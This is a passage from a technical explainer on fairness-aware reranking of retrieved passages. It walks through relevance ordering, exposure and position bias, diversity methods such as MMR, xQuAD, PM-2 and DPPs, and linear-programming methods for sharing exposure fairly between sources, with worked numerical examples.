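# Fairness-aware reranking of retrieved passages

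## What is reranking, and what can be unfair about a list of passages?

Fairness-aware reranking methods reorder search results to put material that answers the query near the top and to treat the people the results affect fairly. The methods come from information retrieval, the field behind web search and recommendation. Researchers now also apply them to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using retrieved passages placed in its prompt. Only one passage can be first in a list, so any ordering places some people's text above that of others.

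### From query to reader

Before any query arrives, the operator of a search system splits the documents into passages and indexes them. For each query, a component called the retriever must quickly search this index and return a candidate pool, a small selection from what may be millions of passages. A dense retriever, one common kind, turns every passage into a vector in advance and returns those whose vectors best match the query's vector. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that this is fast because the system embeds the corpus only once, but that its precision is limited because the model never processes the query and passage together.

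The reranker works only on the candidate pool, so it can make a closer comparison. It gives each candidate a relevance score, an estimate of how well the passage serves the query, and sorts by that score. Some rerankers prompt a language model to order a whole window of candidates at once, while others prompt it to compare candidates in pairs. Usually the retriever is designed for recall (missing as few relevant passages as possible) and the reranker for precision (getting the right passages to the top). *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) reports that pairing a fast retriever with a slower, more accurate reranker significantly improves retrieval on knowledge-intensive benchmarks.

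The reranked passages go to a reader. In web search, the reader is a person scanning a list of links. In RAG, it is the generator, the language model that writes the answer, and it often receives only the top few passages. Some rerankers also decide how many passages to pass on. In the agentic systems that Tang and colleagues survey, the model chooses when to search and when to stop, so one answer may involve several pools and several rerankings. In all these cases, the reranker can select only from the passages in its pool. *Re³Rank* (2026), which presents a reranker for RAG, therefore measures recall only over the relevant passages that the retriever has found.

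### Why systems sort by relevance

Most systems follow the probability ranking principle, which orders passages by their probability of relevance, highest first. A probability of 0.80 means that 80% of the people who send a given query would find the passage relevant. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) gives the standard justification for this order. A reader starts at the top and stops at some unknown rank, and this order maximises the expected number of relevant passages the reader sees, wherever they stop.

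A small example illustrates the principle and its problem. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes six applicants for a software job, three men and three women, whose relevance to employers differs only slightly. The same example works with six passages in two groups, where a group is a set of passages that share an attribute, such as the publisher's region, the text's political stance or the gender of the person described. The three passages in group A have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three in group B have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75.

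To judge an ordering, researchers commonly use discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) set out together with its normalised form. DCG multiplies the relevance of each passage by a weight that falls with rank, 1/log₂(1 + rank), and adds up the products. Sorted by relevance, the six passages give:

| Rank | Passage | Relevance | Weight | Relevance × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
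| 1 | A1 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 2 | A2 | 0.79 | 0.631 | 0.498 |
| 3 | A3 | 0.78 | 0.500 | 0.390 |
| 4 | B1 | 0.77 | 0.431 | 0.332 |
| 5 | B2 | 0.76 | 0.387 | 0.294 |
| 6 | B3 | 0.75 | 0.356 | 0.267 |

The last column sums to a DCG of 2.581, which no other order can exceed. Swapping two neighbouring passages so that the less relevant one moves up lowers the sum by the difference in their relevance times the difference in weight between their ranks. This holds for any weights that shrink with rank, so the principle does not depend on the logarithm. For A3 and B1, the loss is 0.01 × 0.069, or about 0.0007.

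Normalised DCG (nDCG) divides a list's DCG by the highest DCG obtainable, so that scores for different queries are comparable. The sorted list scores 1. Its reverse, the worst possible order, has a DCG of 2.541 and scores 0.984, so relevance gives very little reason to prefer one order of these six passages to another.

The principle also assumes, as its early proponents openly stated, that the relevance of one document does not depend on the others. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* makes this assumption before introducing the principle, then quotes Goffman's objection that once a reader has seen one document, the information in the next may be worth more or less than before. A passage that repeats the previous one keeps its high score even though it adds nothing new. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle is valid under certain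 assumptions and fails without them, and identified its treatment of each document in isolation as the major problem.

A second weakness is that the scores are only estimates of the true probabilities, which nobody observes. Systems often base these estimates on past behaviour, which can include prejudice. Singh and Joachims remark in a footnote that the 0.03 advantage of the men in their example could come from 3% of employers being biased. They set that problem aside and ask what follows even if the scores are right.

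### Position bias and exposure

The effects of a ranking depend on how much attention each rank gets. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of Cornell undergraduates as they used Google to answer ten set questions, and obtained usable recordings from 29 of them. Before clicking on the first result, participants had looked at the second in 57% of cases, the third in 30% and the sixth in only 4%. Overall, they viewed the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more often.

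That extra clicking might have meant only that Google put the better result first. To test this, the researchers swapped the top two results for some participants in a second round. In 36 of the swapped cases, judges had rated the abstract now in second place as more relevant. Participants clicked only the first link in ten of these and only the second in seven. Only five people saw swapped results, but the direction agrees with the unswapped data, and none of the participants suspected any manipulation. Still, people do not follow rank blindly. When another group saw the whole page in reverse order, the average rank of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03.

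This dependence of attention on rank is called position bias. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found that it varies with the kind of information people are looking for. Those students were also scanning links, and a language model that receives ten passages in one prompt may not favour the same positions.

Exposure is the attention a passage can expect because of its rank. In a fixed order, it is the weight of that rank. Some systems instead use a stochastic ranking, a probability distribution over orderings from which they draw a new ordering each time. Exposure is then the sum, over all ranks, of the probability that the passage gets that rank times the rank's weight. A group's exposure is the mean exposure of its members.

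In the six-passage list, group A has a mean exposure of 0.710 and group B has 0.391. Group B therefore gets 45% less exposure, although the groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03. (Singh and Joachims write 30%, but the discount they specify yields 45%.) The six weights total 3.305 in any order, so raising group B's total exposure lowers group A's by the same amount.

Group B gets less exposure than A under every weighting considered here, but the size of the gap depends partly on which weights we adopt by convention. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* that every such set of weights encodes a model of how people browse. The logarithm is one choice. Another is rank-biased precision, also a standard measure, in which attention shrinks by a constant factor from each rank to the next. With a factor of 0.8, B would get 49% less exposure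 than A; with 0.5, almost 88% less. If a RAG system keeps only the top three passages, B gets no exposure.

Group fairness requires that A and B, taken as wholes, each get a proper share, while individual fairness requires that similar items get similar treatment, which in a ranking means comparable exposure for comparable relevance. A1 has twice the exposure of A3 for a relevance gap of 0.02, but a rule that compares only group averages would miss this disparity because both belong to A. Singh and Joachims note this limit of group constraints and that group fairness becomes individual fairness when each group contains one item. No single fixed order can satisfy individual fairness, because second place always has a smaller weight than first. But systems answer many queries, as Ekstrand and colleagues stress, and can put different documents first on different occasions.

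### Three complaints about the same list

Passages can't be treated unfairly themselves, so a claim that a list of them is unfair must identify the people it is unfair to. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, hold that fairness applies mainly where the data describe people. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish between the providers of items, the consumers who use them and the subjects the items describe. Each group may have a different complaint about the same six passages.

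A ranking can be unfair to providers, meaning the authors, publishers and sites behind the passages, by giving them too little attention. Rank affects whether people read a provider's work and, for some providers, how much they earn. To address this, a reranker adds exposure as a criterion and tries to give each source or group a fair share of it. It is harder to decide what a fair share should be based on. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) observes that many methods aim to allocate exposure by "worthiness" but don't define the term and use relevance instead.

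Consumers can object to what the list leaves out. If A1, A2 and A3 all make the same argument, someone who reads only the top three sees one side of the question. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a doctor who searches for research on a patient's condition and gets studies whose participants did not include people like the patient. They raise this as a possibility and know of no significant research on it. The added criterion here is diversity, which rewards a passage for contributing something that the passages above it lack. This directly answers Goffman's objection. Diversity is meant to serve the reader better, whereas an exposure rule may give the reader a slightly worse list for the sake of the sources.

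Search results can be unfair to the people they describe, even if those people never wrote a passage or typed a query. A common example is an image search for "CEO" that returns mostly white men. The women missing from the page lose nothing directly, but viewers come away with a stereotype. Ekstrand and colleagues also describe a search page that showed a row of celebrities under the heading "Famous Cherokee Indians", though most of them had no documented Cherokee ancestry. The page did little harm to the celebrities, but it misrepresented the Cherokee nation, which had neither supplied the pictures nor used the search engine.

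To protect the people described in passages, some rerankers use an avoid set, a collection of stereotyped or harmful texts assembled by the designer, and rank passages higher when they are unlike anything in it. This addresses passages that are demeaning in themselves. It fits the CEO case poorly, because each photograph may be unobjectionable and only the proportions are wrong. Controlling each group's share of the results addresses that complaint more directly. Neither method can correct a false heading, because reranking only changes the order of results.

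The complaints also apply over different periods. A publisher who comes first on Monday and fourth on Tuesday may have no complaint over the week, but Monday's reader sees only Monday's list. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that fairness to the people described may require every list to be diverse, because alternating between a balanced page and a lopsided one still shows half the audience the lopsided one. A system can therefore be fair to its sources on average while many of its answers are one-sided.

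### Why intervene at the reranking step

Designers can also act before reranking, by removing offensive documents from the corpus, adding neglected ones, or training the retriever with a fairness objective. These changes affect more than reranking does, because they alter which passages enter the candidate pool. They also take more work to try. Changing the corpus requires updating the index, and retraining a dense retriever's passage encoder requires computing new vectors for every passage. Deleting a document also removes it for every query, including the historian's query about propaganda, for which an offensive text is the right result.

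Reranking is a form of what Ekstrand and colleagues call postprocessing, which changes only a system's output, not its data or model. It doesn't require a new index or retraining the retriever or generator, so it also works when the operator rents a model and has no access to its weights. Tang and colleagues likewise note that engineers can add rerankers in general to an existing system. However, reranking adds computation to every query, and the amount grows with the number of candidates. A fairness rule also needs information about each candidate: which group it belongs to, how much it overlaps with the others, or how close it is to the avoid set.

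A fairness rule at the reranking step is also easy to adjust or to limit to certain queries. Singh and Joachims see no need to give library books strong rights when someone is searching for one, but they think the case is different when an employer is looking at job candidates.

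## How do rerankers make a list more diverse, and is diversity the same as fairness?

Diversity rules are older than fairness rules and much easier to get. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding the Right Balance* that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, both include a diversity rule. A developer can turn it on with a single setting, though neither toolkit offers guidance on when to do so. An operator who wants fairer results may well try diversity first. Whether it helps depends on what the rule compares, because a list can vary in wording or topic and still favour the same sources.

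### Penalising repetition

The rule in those toolkits is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) introduced in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. MMR fills the list one rank at a time. At each rank, the reranker gives every remaining candidate the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar passage already chosen

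and takes the candidate with the highest score. Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two passages' vectors. At the first rank there is nothing to compare with, so the most relevant passage wins. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 gives the ordinary relevance order, and lower values penalise repetition more.

Suppose that passage a has taken first place. Candidate b has relevance 0.88 but a similarity of 0.95 to a, perhaps because both report the same press conference. Candidate c has relevance 0.70 and a similarity of only 0.20. With λ = 0.7, the scores are:

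- b: 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.331
- c: 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.430

So c comes second, although b is clearly more relevant. For b to win, λ would have to exceed about 0.81.

Carbonell and Goldstein had five undergraduates search with both MMR and plain relevance ranking, without knowing how either worked. Four of the five chose MMR for a final search task. The students liked MMR for navigating a topic, but preferred plain relevance for looking at closely related documents. The researchers therefore suggest a λ of about 0.3 for a first look and about 0.7 for a narrower follow-up query.

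### Covering the aspects of a query

MMR rewards a passage for being different in any way. Other methods start from a list of the query's meanings or subtopics, called aspects, and try to cover them. For the query "java", the aspects could be the programming language, the island and the coffee.

Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010) proposed one such method, xQuAD, in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*. It also picks one passage at a time. The score of a candidate d for query q is

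(1 − λ) × P(d|q) + λ × Σᵢ [ P(qᵢ|q) × P(d|qᵢ) × Πⱼ (1 − P(dⱼ|qᵢ)) ]

Here P(d|q) is the candidate passage's relevance to the whole query. The sum has one term for each aspect qᵢ, which multiplies the aspect's importance, the candidate's relevance to it and the probability that no passage dⱼ already in the list has satisfied it. The weight λ applies to diversity here, whereas in MMR it applies to relevance.

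If a query has two equally important aspects and a has relevance 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second, then adding a to the list leaves a 0.1 chance that the first aspect is unsatisfied and a 0.9 chance that the second is. If b has the same profile as a, its diversity term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If c has relevance 0.1 to the first aspect and 0.8 to the second, its term is 0.365. With b and c's overall relevance at 0.88 and 0.70 respectively, as before, c ranks above b once λ passes about 0.40. With MMR, the same swap happened at a diversity weight of only about 0.19, so a setting that is mild in one method may be strong in another.

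xQuAD avoids redundancy, but it doesn't aim for any particular mix. Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, argue that it should. If 90% of the documents for "java" are about programming and 10% about the island, they consider nine and one a better ten-item list than five and five. Their method, PM-2, borrows the Sainte-Laguë formula, which New Zealand uses to allocate seats in parliament. Ranks are the seats and aspects are the parties. For each rank, the reranker computes a quotient for every aspect:

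v / (2s + 1)

where v is the aspect's popularity and s is the number of ranks it already holds. The aspect with the largest quotient gets the rank. In the "java" case, programming takes the first four ranks with quotients of 90, 30, 18 and 12.9. At the fifth rank, both aspects have a quotient of 10. Whichever wins the tie, the island gets one of the ten places, at rank five or six. The list of ten is exactly proportional, but a generator that received only the top four passages would get nothing about the island.

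This calculation assumes that each passage belongs to one aspect. PM-2 drops the assumption. After choosing the aspect for a rank, it scores each candidate as

λ × (quotient of the chosen aspect × relevance to it) + (1 − λ) × Σ (quotient × relevance) over the other aspects

so a passage that serves several aspects can beat one that is slightly better on the chosen aspect alone. The winner then uses up part of a seat for each aspect. A passage with relevance 0.6 to programming and 0.2 to the island adds three quarters of a seat to programming's count and one quarter to the island's.

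### Scoring a whole set

A determinantal point process (DPP) assigns a probability to every possible set of passages, and the probability is higher when the passages are relevant and unlike each other. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017) adapted DPPs to recommendation in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*. They build a matrix whose entry for passages i and j is relevance of i × relevance of j × their similarity. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that covers its passages.

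For two passages, the determinant is the product of their squared relevance scores, multiplied by (1 − similarity²). Passage a is in both {a, b} and {a, c}, so its relevance cancels out. That leaves 0.88² × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.076 for {a, b} and 0.70² × (1 − 0.20²) = 0.470 for {a, c}, so {a, c} is about six times as probable.

Finding the most probable set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. Systems instead use a greedy procedure that starts with the most relevant passage and repeatedly adds the one that raises the logarithm of the determinant most. Geometrically, each passage is an arrow whose length is its relevance, and each step adds the arrow that extends furthest outside the space spanned by the arrows already chosen.

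A DPP catches a kind of redundancy that comparing passages in pairs can miss. Suppose a list has two unrelated passages and a third that combines them, so that its vector lies halfway between theirs. The third passage's similarity to each is 0.71, and MMR penalises it no more than a passage equally similar to only one of them. A DPP gives the set containing all three a probability of zero.

The basic DPP has no parameter for trading relevance against diversity. Chen and colleagues add one by giving weight θ to the summed relevance and 1 − θ to the logarithm of the determinant of the similarity matrix. In *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming*, Lu and Sidiropoulos (2026) object that θ is hard to interpret because the relevance term has fixed limits, while the logarithm falls without limit as two passages become nearly identical.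 They also point out that the greedy procedures for MMR and DPPs have no general guarantee of finding a set close to the best one.

### Measuring diversity with α-nDCG

Ordinary nDCG gives full credit for a relevant passage even if it repeats the one above. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, modify it to reduce the credit for repetition. They divide the information a reader might want into "nuggets", such as the answers to separate questions. A document's gain is

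Σᵢ J(d, i) × (1 − α)^rᵢ

where J(d, i) is 1 if the document contains nugget i and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the number of higher-ranked documents that contain it. The usual rank discount then applies, and dividing by the best obtainable total gives α-nDCG. With α = 0, repetition costs nothing.

"Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation" uses the example of a search for Norwegian Cruise Line, judged by six questions about the company. The first document answers two questions and has a gain of 2. The second and third both repeat one of those answers. With α = 0.5, the gain for an answer halves each time it is repeated, so their gains are 0.5 and 0.25. After discounting by rank, the three gains add up to 2.44. The best order has gains of 2, 2 and 1 and a discounted total of 3.76, so the original list has an α-nDCG of 0.65 at rank three.

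α-nDCG favours methods that are given the aspects. In tests by Santos and colleagues on 50 web queries from TREC, a US-run series of search evaluations, MMR lowered the α-nDCG of a standard keyword ranking at rank ten from 0.186 to 0.150. xQuAD raised it to 0.227 when given the assessors' own list of aspects. When the aspects were query suggestions from three commercial search engines, xQuAD never raised the keyword ranking's score above 0.186, although it did improve the rankings of two other retrieval models in some settings.

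Dang and Croft compared all three methods on TREC's 2010 queries:

| Method | α-nDCG, assessors' aspects | α-nDCG, search-engine suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance only | 0.324 | 0.327 |
| MMR | 0.335 | 0.336 |
| xQuAD | 0.407 | 0.358 |
| PM-2 | 0.455 | 0.437 |

PM-2 does well even with imperfect aspects and on a measure it was not designed for, but it depends heavily on the candidate pool. If the pool has nothing relevant to an aspect, PM-2 still reserves ranks for that aspect and fills them with irrelevant documents. When the pool covered less than half of a query's aspects, PM-2 worsened the results for more queries than it improved.

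### Why a diverse list can be unfair

Singh and Joachims argue that diversity and fairness differ in whom they serve. A designer may diversify results because the query is ambiguous, because repetition wastes the reader's time, or because showing varied results teaches the system what readers like. All three reasons serve the reader, so diversification has the same goal as sorting by relevance but uses a better measure of what the reader gains. Fairness to sources doesn't change that measure, but adds requirements for how the items themselves are treated.

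The MMR example shows how diversity and fairness can conflict. Suppose a has relevance 0.90 and b has 0.88, and they come from different publishers. Their relevance is so close that the publishers deserve almost equal attention. MMR puts a first and then moves b below c, whose relevance is only 0.70, because b repeats a's content. The reader benefits, but b's publisher loses its place because b scored 0.02 lower than a.

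A list can easily meet one standard and fail the other. In the earlier example, the six passages from groups A and B are almost equally relevant. If each covers a different aspect, no order repeats an aspect, and sorting by relevance gives a perfect α-nDCG, but group B still gets 45% less exposure than group A.

Now suppose all six passages reprint the same news agency story. If one group gets ranks 1, 5 and 6 and the other gets 2, 3 and 4, their mean exposures are 0.581 and 0.521. Swapping the groups on every second query makes their exposures equal over time. This is largely fair to the sources, but the reader learns nothing new after the first passage.

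Diversity and fairness are harder to separate when the people owed fair treatment are readers. Clarke and colleagues give the example of the query "UPS", which usually means the parcel company but sometimes the University of Puget Sound. Sorting by probability of relevance can fill the page with links about the parcel company and leave people looking for the university with nothing. Including a result about the university makes the list more diverse and treats that minority of readers better.

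### Diversification as a fairness method

A designer can also use xQuAD or PM-2 for fairness by replacing the aspects with groups, and the popularity of each aspect with a target distribution (the group shares that a fair list should match). The code runs unchanged, and PM-2 then works much like a quota. Sarwar, Addanki and Montazeralghaem bring proportional diversification closer to methods that share out exposure. They use linear programming to maximise relevance while keeping topics proportional on average, rather than in every list. With topics found by a statistical model, this raised α-nDCG by 5.5% over PM-2.

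Tu, Li and colleagues tested the substitution in *THUIR at the NTCIR-17 FairWeb-1 Task*, their report on a shared evaluation held in Japan in 2023. The task had 45 queries looking for researchers, films or YouTube content in a collection of about 50 million web pages. Besides relevance, it scored how closely the results matched target distributions for attributes such as researchers' gender, films' region of origin and YouTube creators' subscriber numbers. The team submitted five runs, and the official score combining relevance and group fairness came out as follows:

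| Run | Uses group information | Researchers | Films | YouTube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined keyword rankings | No | 0.570 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Learned ranker with neural relevance scores | No | 0.591 | 0.613 | 0.345 |
| Attributes added to the query text | Yes | 0.522 | 0.610 | 0.361 |
| PM-2 | Yes | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.411 |
| xQuAD | Yes | 0.518 | 0.507 | 0.352 |

PM-2 was best for YouTube, but the learned ranker beat it on the other two topics even though it used no group information. Few of these differences are reliable, since on each topic the team's runs significantly outperformed only the bottom two or three of the 28 runs in the evaluation. Tu and colleagues conclude that their fairness-aware methods had no significant advantage over ranking by relevance alone.

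This is weak evidence against the idea because the group labels were poor. To estimate the gender balance of a page about researchers, the team counted gendered words in its text. For films and YouTube creators, they extracted names from each page, looked up ten at random and used whatever they found. xQuAD was also at a disadvantage because it worked from keyword scores, while PM-2 had a neural reranker. Tu and colleagues suggest that ranking by relevance did well on fairness because more relevant pages mention more of the people or films, and these happened to come from a mix of groups. That would not help where relevance itself favours one group.

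### Diversity of viewpoint and false balance

Diversity and fairness are especially hard to separate when the groups are opinions. A reader may want to see both sides of a dispute, and the people on each side may want to be heard. Singh and Joachims include the second concern among their motivating cases, describing it as giving speakers fair access to willing listeners.

A reranker can balance views only if it has information about which view each passage expresses. The usual method is to state a claim, such as "rent control reduces the supply of housing", and label each passage as supporting it, opposing it or neither. People can do the labelling, or a language model can do it faster. Labelling every passage with its publisher's political leaning takes less work, but it will mislabel a guest column by someone with opposing views. Labelling the text directly can also produce errors, for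 example when an article quotes a claim at length to refute it.

MMR is a poor substitute for stance labels. "Rent control reduces supply" and "rent control does not reduce supply" share almost all their words, so their vectors may be close together. MMR could then discard the opposing passage as a repeat.

The main objection to balancing views is that it can make a poorly supported one look respectable. Suppose a pool of 20 passages on whether vaccines cause autism has 18 that report no link and two that assert one. A reranker that alternates sides would put both dissenting passages in the top four, and a reader could easily conclude that experts are evenly split. This can happen even without stance labels, because a redundancy rule may treat the second passage reporting no link as a repeat of the first and promote a dissenting one instead. Clarke and colleagues concede that repetition can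 be useful because it may increase a reader's confidence that something is correct. Without it, readers also lose a sign of how widely people agree.

One reply is to make the shares proportional instead of equal. With 18 passages against two, the Sainte-Laguë formula gives the dissenting view one of the first ten places, at rank five or six. But these shares depend on who publishes the most, and if experts ignore a rumour, most of the passages about it may come from believers. A designer could instead base the target shares on a systematic review or a survey of specialists. That is better for factual questions, but somebody has to choose the authority, and a correct minority may get little space until the authority's position changes.

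Another reply is to balance views only where the disagreement is about values or the evidence is mixed. This seems right to me as a default for medical and scientific queries, but the hard part is then deciding which questions are settled. In RAG, the generator can also describe one view as much better supported, but it can do this reliably only if the passages or its training indicate how strong the support is.

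### Do diverse passages improve RAG answers?

In RAG, near-copies take up places in the prompt that other evidence could use. *Vendi-RAG* (2025) reduces this repetition by scoring the diversity of the whole set of passages and combining that score with similarity to the query, giving diversity more weight for complex questions. Brouillette and colleagues report that it improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over an adaptive RAG baseline on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need evidence from more than one document. They also describe DF-RAG, a variant of MMR that chooses the level of diversity for each query and raised F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 4–10% over ordinary RAG.

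Neither result isolates the effect of diversity. Vendi-RAG also uses extra language model calls to judge and refine its answers. DF-RAG selects from long texts cut into fixed-length pieces, a setting that Brouillette and colleagues consider redundant by construction. Most of its gain comes from adjusting the diversity level to the query.

Other tests found less benefit. Lu and Sidiropoulos report "consistent albeit modest" improvements in answers over plain top-k retrieval on ambiguous questions and questions with a list of answers, where variety should help most. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that MMR consistently lowered nDCG at rank ten in specialised collections. This is weak evidence about answer quality, since nDCG doesn't take repetition into account.

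Brouillette and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how redundant the candidate pool is. They added near-duplicates to pools in controlled amounts and, separately, cut documents into overlapping pieces, as many working systems do. Diversification reduced relevance, evidence coverage and answer quality in clean pools, but it helped in redundant pools, provided the question needed several pieces of evidence.

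One of their HotpotQA questions needs the articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours and George V. Plain similarity search returned the honours lists for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, but not the article on George V. MMR with λ = 0.5 kept the 1925 list but then added articles on Edward VII, George Champagne and Julius Meinl V, which the question didn't need. The researchers' reranker found both articles. It penalises a passage only when a similar passage is closer to the query, so it removes near-copies without rewarding passages just for being different.

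They recommend estimating how many distinct documents the ordinary top results contain, and diversifying only if the question needs more pieces of evidence than that. For a question that one passage can answer, the rule leaves the relevance order unchanged. This makes sense if diversity is only a means to better answers, but on those questions the rule would not help a publisher with a claim to exposure, even if its passages often ranked just below the top result.

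## How can exposure be shared fairly between sources?

No single ordering of the six passages gives groups A and B equal exposure. The six rank weights total 3.305, so an equal split would give each group 1.652. The group holding rank 1 gets 1.000 from that passage alone, so even if its other two passages come last, with weights of 0.387 and 0.356, its total is 1.743. Methods for sharing exposure therefore vary the order from one query to the next and aim for fair shares over many queries.

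### From a list to a table of probabilities

Searching every possible mixture of orderings is impractical for long lists, since six passages have 720 orderings and twenty have more than 10¹⁸. Singh and Joachims instead use a table P with one row for each passage and one column for each rank. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that passage i appears at rank j. Each row adds up to 1 because every passage must appear somewhere, and each column adds up to 1 because every rank holds exactly one passage. A table with these properties is called doubly stochastic. For N passages it has only N² entries, or 36 for six passages.

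The table is enough to calculate both exposure and relevance. If vⱼ is the weight of rank j and uᵢ is the relevance of passage i, then

exposure of passage i = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ × vⱼ

expected DCG = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ × Pᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Both formulas are linear in the entries of P, so finding the best table is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The solver finds the table with the highest expected DCG, subject to the row and column sums and one or more fairness constraints, which must also be linear. Without a fairness constraint, it returns the ordinary relevance order as a table of ones and zeros.

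Suppose the constraint is that the two groups' mean exposures are equal. For the six passages, the solution is:

| Passage | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

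Each group has a mean exposure of 0.551. Expected DCG is 2.570, compared with 2.581 for the sorted list, a loss of 0.4%.

A search page can't display probabilities, so the last step converts the table into orderings. The Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem guarantees that every doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of orderings. To find them, an algorithm picks an ordering that uses only non-zero cells, gives it a weight equal to the smallest value in those cells, subtracts that weight from each of them, and repeats with what remains. Each round reduces at least one cell to zero. A table for N passages needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 orderings, which is 26 for six passages.

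The parity table needs only two rankings, A1-B1-A2-B2-A3-B3 and B1-A1-B2-A2-B3-A3, each with a weight of one half. For each query, the system picks one of them at random with equal probability. Singh and Joachims suggest deriving the random choice from the user's identity, so someone who repeats a search gets the same order.

### Three constraints on exposure

Singh and Joachims propose three fairness constraints. In the formulas below, Exposure(G) is group G's mean exposure and U(G) is its mean relevance. CTR(G) is its mean click rate, assuming the probability of a click is exposure times relevance.

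- Demographic parity: Exposure(A) = Exposure(B)
- Disparate treatment: Exposure(A) / U(A) = Exposure(B) / U(B)
- Disparate impact: CTR(A) / U(A) = CTR(B) / U(B)

Demographic parity gives groups equal average exposure regardless of relevance, while the disparate treatment constraint makes exposure proportional to relevance. The disparate impact constraint is closer to parity. It equalizes each group's click rate divided by its mean relevance, and this ratio is the group's average exposure weighted by relevance. Equalizing it has almost the same effect as equalizing unweighted exposure, unless relevance varies a lot within a group.

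The linear program gives these results for the six passages. In the last row, each passage is its own group, and its exposure must be proportional to its relevance.

| Constraint | Mean exposure, A | Mean exposure, B | DCG | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.710 | 0.391 | 2.581 | – |
| Demographic parity | 0.551 | 0.551 | 2.570 | 0.4% |
| Disparate treatment | 0.561 | 0.540 | 2.571 | 0.4% |
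| Disparate impact | 0.551 | 0.550 | 2.570 | 0.4% |
| Proportional for each passage | 0.561 | 0.540 | 2.562 | 0.7% |

To satisfy the disparate treatment constraint, the system puts A first on 57% of queries instead of 50%. The individual version, which treats each passage as its own group, lowers ranking quality more because it also evens out exposure within groups. Under parity, exposure within group A ranges from 0.815 to 0.372. Under the individual version, exposure across all six passages ranges only from 0.569 to 0.533.

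Singh and Joachims report similar figures for their six job applicants. Requiring parity lowered DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031, also a loss of 0.4%. Their totals are higher because they use the natural logarithm and slightly higher relevance scores. In the sorted list, men got 1.7483 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as women. The disparate treatment constraint brought this ratio to 1.

These losses are small because the groups are almost equally relevant. Singh and Joachims also consider men with relevance 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and women with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Parity produces the same alternating lists, so roughly every second result is almost irrelevant to the employer. With the weights used here, DCG falls by 21%.

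The disparate treatment constraint has no solution in this case. The men are about 40 times as relevant on average, so the constraint requires that they get about 40 times the exposure, but even the sorted list gives them only 1.82 times as much. Singh and Joachims point out that adding documents from neither group widens the range of possible ratios, but with a logarithmic discount, the women would have to appear below rank 10¹⁷ to reach that ratio. A six-item list can't satisfy the constraint even when one group is half as relevant as the other.

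Whether a list counts as unfair can also depend on the constraint. Singh and Joachims tested constraints on 25 news articles, 15 from one feed and 10 from another. Sorting by relevance put the smaller feed's first article at rank 5. The parity constraint moved it to rank 1 or 2, but the disparate treatment constraint changed almost nothing, because the original list nearly satisfied it.

### Keeping accounts over many queries

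The coin toss works if the same query keeps returning with the same candidates. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, handle changing queries by keeping an account for each source. They call the result amortised fairness. After every ranking, the system adds to each source's account the attention it received and the relevance it had, both scaled so that they total 1 across the list. Unfairness is the sum of the gaps:

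Σᵢ | total attention of source i − total relevance of source i |

For each new query, the system picks the ordering that minimizes this sum while keeping the list's nDCG at or above a threshold θ. With θ = 1 it can only reorder tied passages, and with θ = 0 it can use any order.

Suppose the six passages come from six sources and the system has shown the sorted list once. A1 has received 30% of the attention with 17% of the relevance, while B3 has received 11% with 16%. If the system ranked sources by how far their share of attention fell below their share of relevance, the next reader would see the first list in reverse, with an nDCG of 0.984. Requiring an nDCG of at least 0.99 would rule that out and allow only a milder change.

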